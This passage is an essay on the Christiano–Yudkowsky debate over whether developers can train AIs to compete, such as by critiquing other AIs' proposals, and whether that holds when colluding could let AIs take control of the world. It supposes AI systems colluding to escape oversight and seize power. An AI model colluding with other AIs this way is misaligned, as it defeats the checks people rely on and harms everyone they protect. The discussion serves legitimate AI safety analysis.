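Christiano questions whether the AIs' incentives matter as much as Yudkowsky assumes. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he argues that developers can use training to select AIs that compete, for example by searching for one that raises convincing objections to other AIs' proposals, without having to persuade the AIs that competing is in their interest. Yudkowsky would then have to show both that AIs would cooperate with each other and that the behaviour people can verify and reward wouldn't restrain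 them. Christiano accuses him of switching between these two claims, but adds that he may have misunderstood Yudkowsky's point 35.

Christiano is right that selection can produce AIs that compete even when they would gain by cooperating. Companies similarly promote auditors who find fraud, whether or not those auditors would gain more by taking bribes. But training selects for how AIs behave in the situations it includes, and developers can't safely include one where colluding would really give the AIs control of the world. Christiano's reply therefore depends on AIs that learned to compete in training continuing to do so when they could take control by colluding.
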